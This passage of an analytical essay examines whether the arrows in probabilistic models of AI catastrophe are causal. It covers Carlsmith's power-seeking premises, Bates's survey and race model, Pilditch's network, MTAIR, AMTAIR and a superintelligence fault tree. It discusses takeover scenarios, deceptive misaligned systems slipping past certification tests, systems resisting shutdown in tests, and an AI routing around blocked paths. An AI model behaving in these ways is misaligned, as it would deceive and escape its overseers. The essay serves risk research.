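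Yudkowsky goes further in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, which ends by advising readers not to use this style of reasoning at all. One case he calls egregious is a page on which Kaufman estimated the chances of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) working. Kaufman replied, and a commenter who had read the exchange thought the charge was mistaken. The commenter also complained that the name "multiple stage fallacy" invites people to treat having several stages as an error in itself, without showing that any particular probability is wrong. Others have made the same point by noting that the chain rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is correct.

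The critics of the name have the stronger argument. A forecaster who makes none of the three mistakes gets the right answer from stages, and writing the stages down lets other people find mistakes. The warning is still useful to anyone reading a graph of AI risk, because conditioning on several imagined events is hard and the finished graph doesn't show whether the author did it correctly. A reader can ask the author for the probability of the last stage by itself, and then for its probability given that all the others happened. If the two answers are the same, the author either thinks the stages are unrelated or has forgotten the condition.

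*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* observes that arguments listing many routes to a catastrophe can err in the opposite direction, making it look too likely. If ten independent routes each have a probability of 3%, the probability that at least one leads to catastrophe is 26%. Someone who gives each route 10% because they are reluctant to go lower gets 65%. Shared uncertainty also has the opposite effect here, lowering the probability of catastrophe. If six routes either all have probability 0.1 or all have probability 0.6, with equal credence in each case, the probability of at least one leading to catastrophe is 73.2%, whereas treating them as independent at 0.35 gives 92.5%. Ignoring shared uncertainty therefore makes a catastrophe look too unlikely if everything has to go wrong and too likely if any one route is enough.

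### Froolow's survey of AI risk

The health economist Alex Bates, who posts online as Froolow, entered *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* in an essay contest on AI risk. The essay focuses on uncertainty about the stages leading to catastrophe, and its best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI is 1.6%. Bates put six questions based on Joseph Carlsmith's premises to readers of three online forums where people discuss AI risk. Forty-two people answered, of whom 14 described themselves as at least marginally expert. Averaging the answers to each question and multiplying the averages gave 18.7%.

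Bates then borrowed a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used in 2018 to explain why astronomers see no signs of other civilisations. For each of the six questions, a program picked a respondent's answer separately at random, then multiplied the six answers together. It repeated this 5,000 times. About half the products were below 3%, and about one in twenty was above 50%. Low answers affect the product more than high ones, because a single 10% caps it at 10% whatever the other answers are. Bates concluded that the risk is more likely than not to be under 3%.

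To summarise the 5,000 results, Bates converted each into odds, took the geometric mean (the 5,000th root of their product, in effect) and converted that back into a probability. This is the source of the 1.6%. Readers objected both to the mixing of answers and to the choice of average. Figures that Bates gave in reply to them show how much each choice matters:

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
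|---|---|---|
| Multiplying each respondent's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Multiplying answers from different respondents | 9.65% | 1.6% |

The rows are not perfectly comparable because some respondents skipped questions. Still, the fall from 17.3% to 9.65% is the same kind of gap as the one between 26.8% and 7.5% in the six-stage example. People who gave a high answer to one question tended to give high answers to others, and picking each answer from a different person removes that pattern. One reader illustrated this with two imaginary respondents. Aida gives each of the six stages 10%, which makes a catastrophe a one-in-a-million event, while Bjorn gives each stage 99%, which makes it 94% likely. The average of their conclusions is 47%. Mixing their answers at random gives an average of only 2.6%, because 62 of the 64 possible combinations include answers from both people and so match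 neither person's beliefs.

Bates accepted that correlation was the strongest objection to the method. The survey's answers were more correlated than chance would produce, but mostly on the question of whether alignment is hard, and Bates thought an error of about half was tolerable when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude. Whether mixing different respondents' answers is a mistake depends on why the answers are correlated. Mixing removes a bias if some people are gloomy about everything, but it removes part of their reasoning if they think that one fact, such as very capable AI, would make every stage more likely. The survey data don't show which explanation is right. But respondents were asked for probabilities conditional on the earlier stages, which each of them understood in their own way, and that is a reason to keep each person's answers together.

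The choice of average made an even larger difference. Bates's own results give a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone would add at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7%, to the overall probability of catastrophe, which is already more than 1.6%. If the figures describe worlds we might be in, the overall probability has to be the arithmetic mean. For example, suppose a bet pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss, and the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The arithmetic mean is 25%, so the bet gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to about 9%, so somebody who relied on it would turn down a good bet.

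The geometric mean is easier to defend as a way to pool several people's forecasts, where it is a common default. It is also sensitive to extreme answers, and the result rose to about 7% after Bates removed outliers from the survey. Bates had only a weak preference for the geometric mean and regarded the spread of results as the main finding. To explain why the spread matters, Bates described a house that has either a 1% or a 50% chance of catching fire each year, depending on which electrician wired it. The owner should find out who did the wiring, not just insure the house as though the risk were somewhere in between.

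That comparison works because the electrician is a fact about the house, whereas a spread of opinions need not correspond to any such fact. One respondent might put the risk at 50% because she thinks it depends on something like a coin toss in 2040. Another might say 50% because he thinks alignment is equally likely to be very easy or nearly impossible. Their survey answers are the same, but only the second respondent believes in low-risk and high-risk worlds. Even where such worlds exist, a decision-maker needs to know what separates them. If it is the difficulty of alignment, research can reveal which world we are in but may not be able to change it. If it is whether careless developers can afford to build advanced AI, a government might be able to move us from one world to the other.

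### Counting one reason several times

Arguments can overlap, as respondents and reviewers do. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which describes MTAIR's version of Carlsmith's model, warns that one cannot simply count the arguments for a position, because their assumptions nearly always overlap substantially. An author who draws a support arrow for each argument and treats the arrows as independent evidence counts each shared assumption once for every argument that uses it.

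The overlap can cancel the whole benefit of extra evidence, as an example with invented figures shows. Three laboratories each apply the same test for hidden goals to a different copy of a system, and all three get a positive result. If the test is sound, it gives a positive result with probability 0.8 when the system has hidden goals and 0.2 when it does not. But the test has a 50% chance of being unsound, in which case it is always positive. An analyst starts with a credence of 0.4 that the system has hidden goals.

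One positive result has a probability of 0.9 if the system has hidden goals and 0.6 if it does not, so it multiplies her odds by 1.5 and raises her credence to 50%. If she treats the three results as independent, she multiplies by 1.5 three times and reaches 69%. The correct calculation considers a sound and an unsound test separately. All three results are positive with probability 0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 = 0.756 if the system has hidden goals, and 0.5 × 0.2³ + 0.5 = 0.504 if it does not. The ratio is still 1.5, so her credence stays at 50%. The second and third results are what she would expect from a system with hidden goals, but they also raise her credence that the test is unsound, and therefore always comes out positive, to 83%.

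A fourth positive result would not help her much either. She needs to check the test, for instance on a system she knows to be harmless. If the test passes, all three existing results become stronger evidence.

Arguments rarely overlap this completely. Two arguments that alignment is hard might both assume that future systems will pursue long-term goals but use different evidence about how training shapes those goals, so discarding either argument would lose evidence. Drawing the shared assumption as its own node lets an author keep both arguments and lets a reader who rejects the assumption see everything that depends on it.

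### Ways to allow for dependence

If the author can identify the shared unknown, the best remedy is usually to add it as a common parent. In the engineer's graph, a node for the failure rate has arrows to both safeguards, and each safeguard has a table with the entries 0.1 and 0.5. The graph then gives the right probability of a joint failure and the right update when one safeguard fails. It also correctly implies that disabling one safeguard does not affect the other. The NRC's procedure for reactors does the same thing by simulation, drawing one failure rate in each run for a group of similar components and using it for every component in the group. Bates's program could have kept each respondent's answers together in a similar way.

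An author may think that two estimates would be wrong together without being able to say why. She can represent this with a copula, a function that combines separate probability distributions into a joint one without changing any of them. She keeps her probability for each event and chooses only how strongly the events are linked. The most common kind, the Gaussian copula, treats each safeguard as having a hidden score drawn from a bell curve and failing when that score is in the lowest 30% of the curve. The scores are correlated, and a correlation of about 0.31 makes both safeguards fail with probability 13%, as in the common-parent graph.

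Two models that agree about pairs can still disagree about larger groups, as happens with four safeguards that each fail with probability 30%:

| Assumption | A given pair fails | All four fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 9% | 0.8% |
| Common parent, rate 0.1 or 0.5 | 13% | 3.1% |
| Gaussian copula that matches the 13% | 13% | 4.1% |
| No assumption about dependence | 0–30% | 0–30% |

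A copula also has no causal arrows. The author can use it to work out how much to revise a credence after seeing one safeguard fail, but not whether disabling that safeguard would affect the others. She has to decide that separately, and the answer depends on whether the correlation comes from her ignorance, from a common cause or from one safeguard's influence on another.

The last row of the table uses bounds that hold for any two events A and B with probabilities *a* and *b*:

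max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(*a*, *b*)

The joint probability is highest when the less likely event never happens without the other, and lowest when the events overlap as little as their probabilities allow. For six stages with an overall probability of 65% each, it can be anywhere from 0 to 65%, a range too wide to be much use. For six stages at 90% each, the range is 40% to 90%, so the risk is at least 40% however the stages are related.

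Even a wide range can be enough to make a decision. If a regulator would accept any probability up to 35% that both safeguards fail, the engineer does not need to know how they are related, since the probability cannot exceed 30%. If the limit is 10%, she does need to know, because the safeguards would meet it if they were independent but not if they shared the unknown rate. If she is confident only that one failure does not make the other less likely, the lower bound rises to the product, 9%, but the range of 9% to 30% still includes values on both sides of the limit. Testing the method that both safeguards rely on would then help her more than another estimate of either one.

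## How published argument-based models read their own arrows

People can use a graph of AI risk to find where they disagree, or how worried they should be, even if none of its arrows is causal. But to choose a policy with it, they need the arrows from the policy to the catastrophe to be causal. Published models usually come with some account of what their arrows mean, but that meaning does not always fit the model's intended use.

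### From Cottier and Shah's map to MTAIR

In 2019 the AI researchers Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew a map of disputed hypotheses about alignment. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the summary report of the project that built on their map, describes the map's contents as "cruxes", or crucial disagreements. Two researchers have found a crux if, for example, they would fund different safety research because one expects a sudden jump in AI capabilities and the other does not. The map describes how the two of them reason, so it serves its purpose however we read its arrows, whether a jump would cause alignment to fail or would only be a sign of some other danger.

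The MTAIR team added more hypotheses and planned to attach probabilities to them. When the team introduced its map in 2021, it warned that the map "is not a causal model per se". As in Analytica, an arrow means only that information about one node affects the estimate for another. Some arrows do stand for causes, but only because knowing about a cause helps someone estimate its effect. A few arrowheads on the top-level diagram do not mean that one node informs another, because Analytica sometimes draws a two-headed arrow between two groups of nodes when one group contains a copy of a node from the other. The underlying graph has no cycles.

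The team also wanted to help people make decisions. The summary report lists planning and decision support among the possible uses, and examines whether safety research could make AI systems safer. In the team's example, someone choosing an alignment strategy would use the model to see how the value of investments changes if hardware progress speeds up.

That example combines a belief with an action, and only the action needs causal arrows. Suppose, with invented figures, that funding a research programme would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 15% if hardware progress speeds up, and from 8% to 4% if it does not. With a credence of 0.3 in faster progress, the programme would cut the expected risk by 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 4 = 4.3 percentage points. If a new analogy with the history of chip-making raises that credence to 0.6, the expected cut rises to 4.6 points. The arrow from the analogy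 can be purely evidential, since nobody is trying to change the history of chip-making, but the two drops in risk must be effects of the funding.

Funders tend to support research that already looks promising, so under MTAIR's definition an arrow from "well funded" to "successful" would be correct even if another grant would achieve little. The team could still carry out its plan if it marked the arrows that lead forward from each research programme and checked that they were causal, but its general definition of an arrow does not require this.

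### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI has a narrower aim, which is to decide whether the risk is serious. It concerns systems that have advanced capabilities, make plans and understand their strategic situation. Carlsmith gave these conditional probabilities:

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. Such systems are possible and affordable to build | 65% |
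| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| 4. Some misaligned systems seek power in high-impact ways | 65% |
| 5. Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity | 40% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of Carlsmith's original six figures is 5.1%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The new total does not show which premises he had changed his mind about, so it is not enough to update a model built from the original figures.

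The list is only partly a timeline. Premises 4 and 5 are events, and premise 4 has to happen before premise 5. Premises 1, 2 and 3 are conditions that can hold at the same time, so their order is a matter of choice. Companies may want such systems long before they can afford to build them, and alignment does not become hard at some date after the incentives appear. Premise 6 only classifies the result of premise 5, so it adds no later event.

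This matters when somebody uses the list to estimate the effect of changing one premise. Suppose research halves the probability of premise 3, from 40% to 20%. Multiplying the probabilities again gives a risk of 2.6%, as though the research had halved the risk. But easier alignment might also give companies a stronger reason to deploy advanced systems, which would raise the probability of premise 2, even though it comes earlier in the list. A list of conditions allows this, whereas an action in a causal graph cannot affect anything upstream of it.

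Catastrophes outside the chain also add to the total risk. Suppose that if such systems are feasible and wanted but alignment is not especially hard, carelessness still has a 2% chance of leading to catastrophe. The research then cuts the total risk from 5.8% to 3.4%, a reduction of about 41%. None of this undermines Carlsmith's own use of the premises, which is to estimate the risk by this one route.

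### Bates's race between alignment and catastrophe

Bates, whose survey produced the 1.6% estimate, also criticised the structure of Carlsmith's argument in an essay for another contest. Bates complained that people who model AI risk argue at length about probabilities but rarely about which events a model should contain. One exception was the researcher Nate Soares, who pointed out that Carlsmith's list requires six things to go wrong. Soares suggested treating catastrophe as the default and listing what would have to go right.

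Bates's own objection was that multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises ignores which event happens first. If researchers solve alignment before an AI system causes a catastrophe, or if another disaster such as an asteroid impact comes first, the AI catastrophe never happens. Bates therefore built a model of which of three events happens first: a catastrophe from an out-of-control AI, a solution to alignment, or some other disaster. Each arrow leads from one event to the next and has both a probability and a length of time. A program ran the model thousands of times, drawing the times from a survey of people interested in AI risk.

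The survey answers implied a 9.8% risk from out-of-control AI when Bates ignored the order of events, and 6.7% in the race, which accounts for that order. The estimate fell even though the median respondent expected catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and a solution to alignment only in 2060. Those medians don't show that roughly 20% of answers put alignment first. The drop to 6.7% is a correction to the estimate, not a measure of any policy's benefit. Part of the risk it removes also reappears as risk from other disasters, such as nuclear war, so the total risk falls by less than the full three points.

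Another result could be read as advice to delay AI. When Bates set the date of AI's invention to 2070 instead of 2024, the estimated risk roughly halved, because researchers had longer to solve alignment. A real delay would have this effect only if alignment research continued at the same pace without advanced AI to study. Suppose that without a delay, AI would arrive in 2040, cause a catastrophe in 2055, and alignment would be solved in 2060. A ten-year delay moves the catastrophe to 2065, after the solution. But if researchers need 20 years of work with advanced systems, the delay also moves the solution to 2070, which is still too late.

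Bates's arrows are causal enough for this question to apply, because the model includes a mechanism by which alignment prevents catastrophe. The model has no arrow from the invention of AI to progress on alignment. Bates acknowledged a similar gap, noting that neither this model nor Carlsmith's deals well with governments changing their alignment spending in response to the danger. Bates also calculated that each year of delay adds about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome, but doubted that the model was sophisticated enough to support such a judgement.

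### Pilditch's network

Pilditch, a specialist in reasoning under uncertainty, replaced the chain with a Bayesian network of 11 nodes. Pilditch described such a network as an argument map with some mathematics underneath, but also labelled its arrows as running from cause to effect. In the network, a catastrophe requires that somebody has built an artificial general intelligence and that this system has a misaligned goal (motive), enough power (means), and the ability to escape human control (opportunity). The categories in parentheses come from criminal trials.

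To show why structure matters, Pilditch gave an example in which building such a system is feasible with probability 30% and somebody succeeds in 80% of feasible cases, so the system gets built with probability 24%. Pilditch then added a node for incentives, got about 17%, and concluded that leaving out the node had caused an overestimate. But the new figures imply that somebody succeeds in only 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 5% = 56% of feasible cases, not 80%, so the answer fell because the probabilities changed. Adding a parent to a node cannot change the node's overall probability if the old and new probability tables agree, although it can help an author notice that they disagree.

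In the full network, Pilditch put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 1.68%, or 5.32% on the assumption that somebody builds the system. These results average over uncertain inputs. Using only the central value of each input gives 1.6% and 4.9%, close enough to try out some interventions:

| What happens | Risk of catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|
| No further information | 1.6% |
| Somebody learns that a general AI has been built | 4.9% |
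| "Built" set to true from outside | 2.7% |
| Developers can always recognise dangerous features | 0.2% |
| Developers always understand the setting in which they use the AI | 1.2% |

Learning that somebody has built a general AI gives 4.9%, while setting this to true in the model gives only 2.7%, because the news is evidence that a workable design existed and that people wanted it. Pilditch calculated the 4.9% figure, which is the right answer for a forecaster who asks how dangerous the world will be if general AI arrives. The 2.7% figure has no practical meaning because it includes worlds without a workable design, where nobody could build the system.

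The last two rows describe changes people could try to make. Both nodes are at the start of the network, so setting them gives the same result as learning their values. The large benefit of recognising danger depends on one table. Pilditch assumed that if developers can see that a system has misaligned goals and could escape their control, the chance that anybody still wants it is 1%. If competition kept that chance at 30%, recognising the danger would lower the risk only to 1.2%. Pilditch called the figures in this table speculative and marked them as good candidates for further research. The arrow is plausibly causal, but the size of its effect is a guess about how people behave under pressure.

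Other arrows in the network work more like definitions. Pilditch counted a design as workable only if it has features that make misalignment and escape possible. In the network, the AI has enough power for a catastrophe whenever its design is workable and the world around it is vulnerable, so no policy could remove that power without changing at least one of those conditions.

### The 2023 Analytica model

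In 2023, Sammy Martin, Lonnie Chrisman and Aryeh Englander built an interactive version of Carlsmith's premises in Analytica as part of MTAIR. Users move a slider for each premise or choose the estimates given by expert reviewers of Carlsmith's report. The median reviewer's answers imply a 9.15% risk. The model also fits a distribution to the reviewers' disagreement, which suggests that about 10% of experts would put the risk above 17% and about 5% would put it above 27%. Some reviewers have no result because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing up the problem, an objection that the sliders cannot represent.

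Martin, Chrisman and Englander hoped that such models would help people estimate the value of policies as well as the size of the risk. Their precedent was a model that had helped 20 of 22 organisations agree on what to do with disused oil platforms off Santa Barbara. Those organisations were comparing specific options, whereas a slider for "misaligned systems will be hard to avoid" isn't tied to any option. A user who moves it from 40% to 20% may have changed her mind about the premise or may be imagining a successful research programme, and the arithmetic is the same either way. But if she is imagining a programme, she also has to ask whether it would affect the other five premises.

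The final estimate can also understate a policy's effect, because it is a weighted average of the estimates from Carlsmith's argument and from more general considerations. Suppose both give a risk of 10%, and the user gives Carlsmith's argument three times as much weight. A policy that halves the risk would reduce the estimate from Carlsmith's argument to 5%. The general considerations, such as comparisons with earlier technologies, don't take the policy into account, so their estimate stays at 10%. The average falls only to 6.25%, a cut of 37.5% instead of 50%. To evaluate a policy, the user has to revise both estimates or ignore the average.

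### AMTAIR's causal reading

The next model deliberately turns support arrows into causal arrows. Meyer estimated that MTAIR's models took 200 to 400 hours of expert time for each argument, and in a 2025 master's thesis proposed automating the process with language models. The thesis describes the system, called AMTAIR, in the chapter *AMTAIR*.

Meyer wrote arguments down in Argdown's notation but changed what it means. As *Context and Theoretical Foundations* explains, an indented line with a plus sign gives a cause of the line above, rather than a reason for it as in Argdown. A language model reads a text and writes out its structure in this form, then answers a list of questions about probabilities. Other software turns the result into a Bayesian network and draws it.

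Meyer instructed the language model to extract the "implicit causal model" from each text and to look for words such as "causes", "influences" and "depends on". The phrase "depends on" is ambiguous, because an author may write that the risk depends on how fast the human brain evolved and mean only that evolution is a useful comparison. An author may also argue that alignment is hard because systems have resisted being switched off in tests. Meyer's format cannot record the resistance as evidence. The language model could leave it out or wrongly draw it as a cause of hard alignment. It could also draw hard alignment as a cause of the resistance, which would be reasonable but would no longer show that the author offered the resistance as a reason.

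The change of meaning affects objections too. Meyer's software uses Argdown's plus and minus signs only to measure how far a line is indented, so an objection becomes a parent of the claim, just as a supporting reason does. This does no harm if the probability table makes the claim less likely when the objection is true, but the drawing no longer distinguishes objections from supporting reasons.

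AMTAIR produced a network of 23 nodes and 29 arrows from Carlsmith's report. Those nodes form 253 pairs, so 224 pairs have no arrow between them. On a causal reading, each missing arrow means that neither node directly affects the other, but Carlsmith may not have discussed that pair. The language model also had to infer many of the probabilities, because AMTAIR generated more than 100 questions about them and Carlsmith's chain contains only six figures. The questions are about how probable one thing is "if" another is true, without specifying whether "if" means learning that the other thing is true or making it true.

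Meyer acknowledged that the extraction can easily go wrong. In the first attempt, several causal arrows pointed backwards and repeated runs gave different structures. Checking the probabilities would not reliably reveal a backward arrow. Two people later extracted networks by hand from a different paper, on how near-term AI could contribute to existential risk. They agreed closely on the structure, but some of their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points. Their agreement suggests that readers can find the same structure in a text, but it does not show that the text is right about causes, or that readers would still draw every arrow as a cause if they could mark some as evidence.

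Many of the arrows from Carlsmith's report are nevertheless plausibly causal. Companies are more likely to deploy a system if they have strong incentives to do so or if the system hides its faults. The arrow from disempowerment to catastrophe is true by definition, as it was in Carlsmith's list. The arrow from power-seeking to disempowerment also appears to be true by definition, because the table for disempowerment gives it a probability of 1 if power-seeking reaches a sufficient scale and 0 otherwise.

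### Certifying systems before deployment

To show how such a network could inform policy, Meyer considered a law requiring developers to prove that a system is aligned before deploying it. Without the law, the probability that somebody deploys a misaligned system is 0.7. With the law, it falls to between 0.1 and 0.2, and the risk of existential catastrophe falls from about 5% to about 1.2%.

If everything else stays the same, the risk is roughly proportional to the deployment probability. A probability of 0.1 gives a risk of 0.7%, and 0.2 gives 1.4%. A risk of 1.2% corresponds to a deployment probability of about 0.17. Meyer described the certification as 80–90% effective. If that means it would stop 80–90% of the deployments that would otherwise happen, the probability should fall to between 0.07 and 0.14, and the risk to between 0.5% and 1%.

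Proportionality requires deployment to be a cause of the power-seeking that follows, and power-seeking to be a cause of disempowerment. Both are reasonable assumptions. It also requires the law to leave other things unchanged, including the mix of systems that developers deploy. A test of alignment is likely to catch clumsy systems more often than deceptive ones. Suppose half of all misaligned systems are clumsy and lead to catastrophe in 10% of cases once deployed, while the other half are deceptive and lead to catastrophe in 40%. If the law lets through 2% of the clumsy systems and 28% of the deceptive ones, the overall deployment probability is 15%. Proportional scaling would reduce a 5% risk to 1.1%, but the true figure is 1.6%, because nearly all the misaligned systems that pass are deceptive.

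Another condition is that an undeployed system is harmless. If a misaligned system in a developer's laboratory is a fifth as dangerous as a deployed one, reducing the deployment probability from 0.7 to 0.15 lowers the risk only from 5% to 2.1%. The law would reduce the risk even less if developers moved abroad, or if governments relaxed their other precautions because they trusted the certificates. It would reduce the risk more if the prospect of a test led developers to build better-aligned systems.

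Meyer presented the tools for representing policies as what "an ideal implementation" would offer, and the certification law as an example of how somebody might use them. The thesis does not claim to provide software that settles these questions. The ideal implementation would represent policies that act at several levels at once, such as technical development, corporate behaviour and international competition. The certification example leaves out such effects, but an analyst could add them by changing more than one table. In *Discussion*, Meyer wrote that the 5% holds only given Carlsmith's assumptions, and left inferring causes from data to future research. The 1.2% estimate should carry the same condition, along with the further assumption that the law changes only the probability of deployment.

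### The printed figures

The probabilities in the thesis also need correction before use. The extract from the Carlsmith network gives an overall probability of 0.208 for human disempowerment. It gives a probability of 0.95 for existential catastrophe if humanity is disempowered and 0 if it is not. The probability of catastrophe should therefore be 0.208 × 0.95, or about 0.20, but the extract lists it as 0.05.

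Carlsmith's own figures suggest where the error came from. His first three premises, that advanced systems are feasible, that people want them and that alignment is hard, have a joint probability of 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.208. Disempowerment also requires premises 4 and 5, which reduce the probability to about 0.054, and multiplying this by 0.95 gives the expected 5.1%. The drawing software labels each node with its printed overall probability, so the diagram would show 0.21 and 0.05 without any warning that they conflict. If the 0.208 were right, the certification law would start from a risk of 20% and leave about 4%, even with proportional scaling.

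The deployment figure does not come from Carlsmith's list either, because his premise 4 covers deployment and power-seeking together, at 65%. In AMTAIR's extract, 0.70 is the overall probability of deployment. The four probabilities in the table below it depend on incentives and deception, not on whether the system is misaligned. They range from 0.30, with weak incentives and no deception, to 0.90, with strong incentives and deception. An analyst would have to change all four to represent a certification law in this network. Adding a separate deployment step of 0.7 to Carlsmith's chain would require raising the probability of power-seeking after deployment to about 0.93, so that the two still multiply to 0.65.

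The list of Carlsmith's premises in *Context and Theoretical Foundations* does not match his own either. Its six probabilities are 0.80, 0.95, 0.40, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.65, which multiply to 6.4%, although the thesis gives the result as about 5%. The notes to the list have a different set, from 0.65 for the first premise to 0.95 for the last, which multiplies to 4.5%. That set leaves out Carlsmith's 80% for incentives and adds 0.70 for deployment.

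The standard example of rain and a sprinkler contains a similar slip. The tables give rain a probability of 0.2 and the sprinkler a probability of 0.01 if it rains and 0.4 if it does not, so the sprinkler should be on with probability 0.322. The thesis swaps the results, printing 0.322 for wet grass and about 0.448 for the sprinkler. The 0.448 is also slightly too low for wet grass, which has a probability of 0.453 when calculated from the tables. A program that recalculated each overall probability from the tables would catch all of these errors in the networks.

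### Stated meanings and actual uses

| Model | What the authors say the arrows mean | What the arrows express | What the model is for | Does that use hold up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and Shah, 2019 | Relationships between disputed hypotheses | Whatever makes one opinion depend on another | Finding the source of disagreements | Yes, on any reading |
| MTAIR, 2021–22 | Information about one node affects the estimate for another; not causal as such | Causes, evidence and analogies | Mapping debates; later, comparing investments | Yes for mapping; for investments, only if the arrows leading from them are causal |
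| Carlsmith | Each premise is conditional on the earlier ones | Conditions, then two events in sequence, then a definition | Judging whether the risk is serious | Yes, but the premises are not separate policy levers |
| Bates's race | One event follows another after some time | A sequence of events in which alignment can prevent catastrophe | Correcting the estimate for timing; exploring delay | Yes for timing, if the survey dates are sound; for delay, only if alignment research keeps its pace |
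| Pilditch | Cause to effect, and also an argument map | Causes and definitions | Forecasting, and finding which assumptions matter | Yes for forecasting, given the inputs; effects of policies rest on guesses about incentives |
| Martin, Chrisman and Englander, 2023 | Influence, in Analytica's broad sense | Premises in a chain, and a weighted average | Combining opinions; valuing policies | Yes for opinions; for policies, only if users name an action and revise every estimate it affects |
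| *AMTAIR*, 2025 | Cause to effect | Plausible causes and some definitions, as a language model reads the text | Making arguments explicit; eventually, testing policies | Yes for a first draft of an argument; for policies, only after checks on the arrows, the figures and what the policy leaves unchanged |

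## How far scenario and fault-tree models of AI risk are causal

Engineers assess the safety of a reactor or a spacecraft by starting with an accident and asking what could cause it. Researchers have applied the same methods to AI, and their diagrams ought to guide action better than a graph of a person's reasons for concern. Many of the arrows are causal, in the sense that a specific action on one box would change the next. Others only define a term, and in some of the newest models the arrows start at a test score.

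### Gates and causes in a fault tree

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) describes a scenario in which people build a "seed" AI that can improve itself, it becomes far more intelligent than any human, and it gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world and cause a catastrophe. The paper's model, ASI-PATH, is mainly a fault tree. The catastrophe is at the top, and each layer below shows which events could produce those in the layer above. Gates connect the layers. Under an AND gate, the upper event happens only if all the lower ones do, while under an OR gate any one of them is enough.

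A catastrophe requires all six conditions in the third layer: superintelligence of this kind is possible, people create a seed AI, containment fails, people fail to make the AI's goals safe, the AI does not make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it from acting on them.

The branch below "seed AI is created" begins with an OR gate, because a seed AI could have a novel design, copy a whole human brain, or be of some other type. An AND gate joins the three steps needed to copy a brain, which are scanning it in enough detail, translating the scan into a digital form, and running the result as a simulation. These steps are causally ordered, since researchers need a scan before they can translate it, but the AND gate does not show the order. The OR gate expresses a definition, like the arrow from a permanent loss of control to catastrophe, because a simulated brain that can improve itself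 is a seed AI.

Barrett and Baum represent interventions as decision nodes with arrows to the lowest boxes. The five interventions are boards that review risky research, encouragement of safety research, enhancement of human abilities, confinement of the AI, and the use of some AI systems to restrain others. These arrows are causal, since somebody makes the decision and it affects the event in the box. The review boards have a separate arrow to each type of project, because a board might stop a large laboratory more easily than it could stop an AI that emerged from the internet.

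ASI-PATH has no probabilities, but invented ones show how an intervention would work. Suppose scanning has a 50% chance of success, translation has a 40% chance once there is a scan, and simulation has a 50% chance after that. The brain route then has a 10% chance of success. If the other routes together have an independent 20% chance, the probability that somebody creates a seed AI is 28%. A review board that halves the probability of scanning reduces this to 24%. But the researchers it turns away might move to other projects, a response for which the fault tree has no arrow. If that raises the probability of the other routes to 25%, the total is 28.8%, slightly higher than without the board.

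Some missing arrows would matter even if nobody changed projects. Barrett and Baum cite the view that an early seed AI would run on slower hardware, so it would probably improve itself more slowly and be easier to contain. An early AI would also leave less time to design safe goals. A board that delayed projects would therefore affect two other branches, but the tree has no box for when a seed AI is built. Barrett and Baum call their selection of arrows illustrative and say that decisions could affect other boxes too, so a missing arrow does not mean there is no effect.

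In a fault tree, the choice between an OR gate and an AND gate can affect the result more than any probability. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on the AI's self-improvement fail or if people fail to contain the resulting superintelligence, but in the next sentence they say that both failures are required. If the two failures are independent and have probabilities of 50% and 40%, containment fails with probability 70% under the first description and 20% under the second. The second description fits their definition, under which containment fails only when the AI gains its decisive advantage.

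For the measures that would make an AI's goals safe, Barrett and Baum leave the question open and draw gates marked "AND/OR?". Developers could give the seed AI safe goals, make its goals stable, keep it open to correction, or take some other measure before it starts to improve itself. If any one of these would be enough, all four must fail for the AI to be unsafe. If all four are necessary, one failure is enough. Suppose each fails independently with probability 0.5, and a grant for research would halve the probability for one of them:

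| What safety requires | Probability of failure | After the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the four measures | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| All four measures | 93.8% | 90.6% |
| Equal credence in both cases | 50% | 46.9% |

Barrett and Baum suggest assigning a probability to each combination of gates, as in the last row. The resulting average is right for someone who has to decide on the grant now, but it doesn't show that the grant would halve the danger in one case and barely change it in the other.

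### Pathways from a system's properties to social harm

A fault tree needs a list of ways the system can fail, and nobody has a complete list for general-purpose AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts with the system's properties, called aspects. These include its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, and its affordances, such as access to tools. Assessors trace how each aspect could lead to harm in society, and also work backwards from a harm to the aspects that would make it possible. They combine theoretical analysis with test results, estimate the likelihood and severity of each risk in broad bands, and enter their estimates in a workbook that produces a report card.

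The pathways are meant as causal chains, even when an assessor traces them backwards. Someone who starts from a stolen database and asks what would let an AI steal it is looking for possible causes. Many of the links also suggest a specific action, such as removing the system's access to a tool.

The bands make it hard to tell how much such an action would achieve. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend coarse bands, for example orders of magnitude, because nobody has the data for exact probabilities. If a band runs from 0.1% to 1%, a safeguard that cuts a risk from 0.8% to 0.2% removes three quarters of it without changing its band, while one that cuts a risk from 0.11% to 0.09% moves it to a lower band. The report card can show which risks deserve attention first, but someone choosing between safeguards needs finer estimates.

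The AI itself creates a second difficulty. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running, and warn that an AI could find ways to fail that no designer anticipated. Pearl's assumption of autonomy is reasonable for a valve, but an AI pursuing a goal might look for another route when an engineer blocks one, so the assessor has to ask what the system would do instead.

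### Nine models of cyberattack

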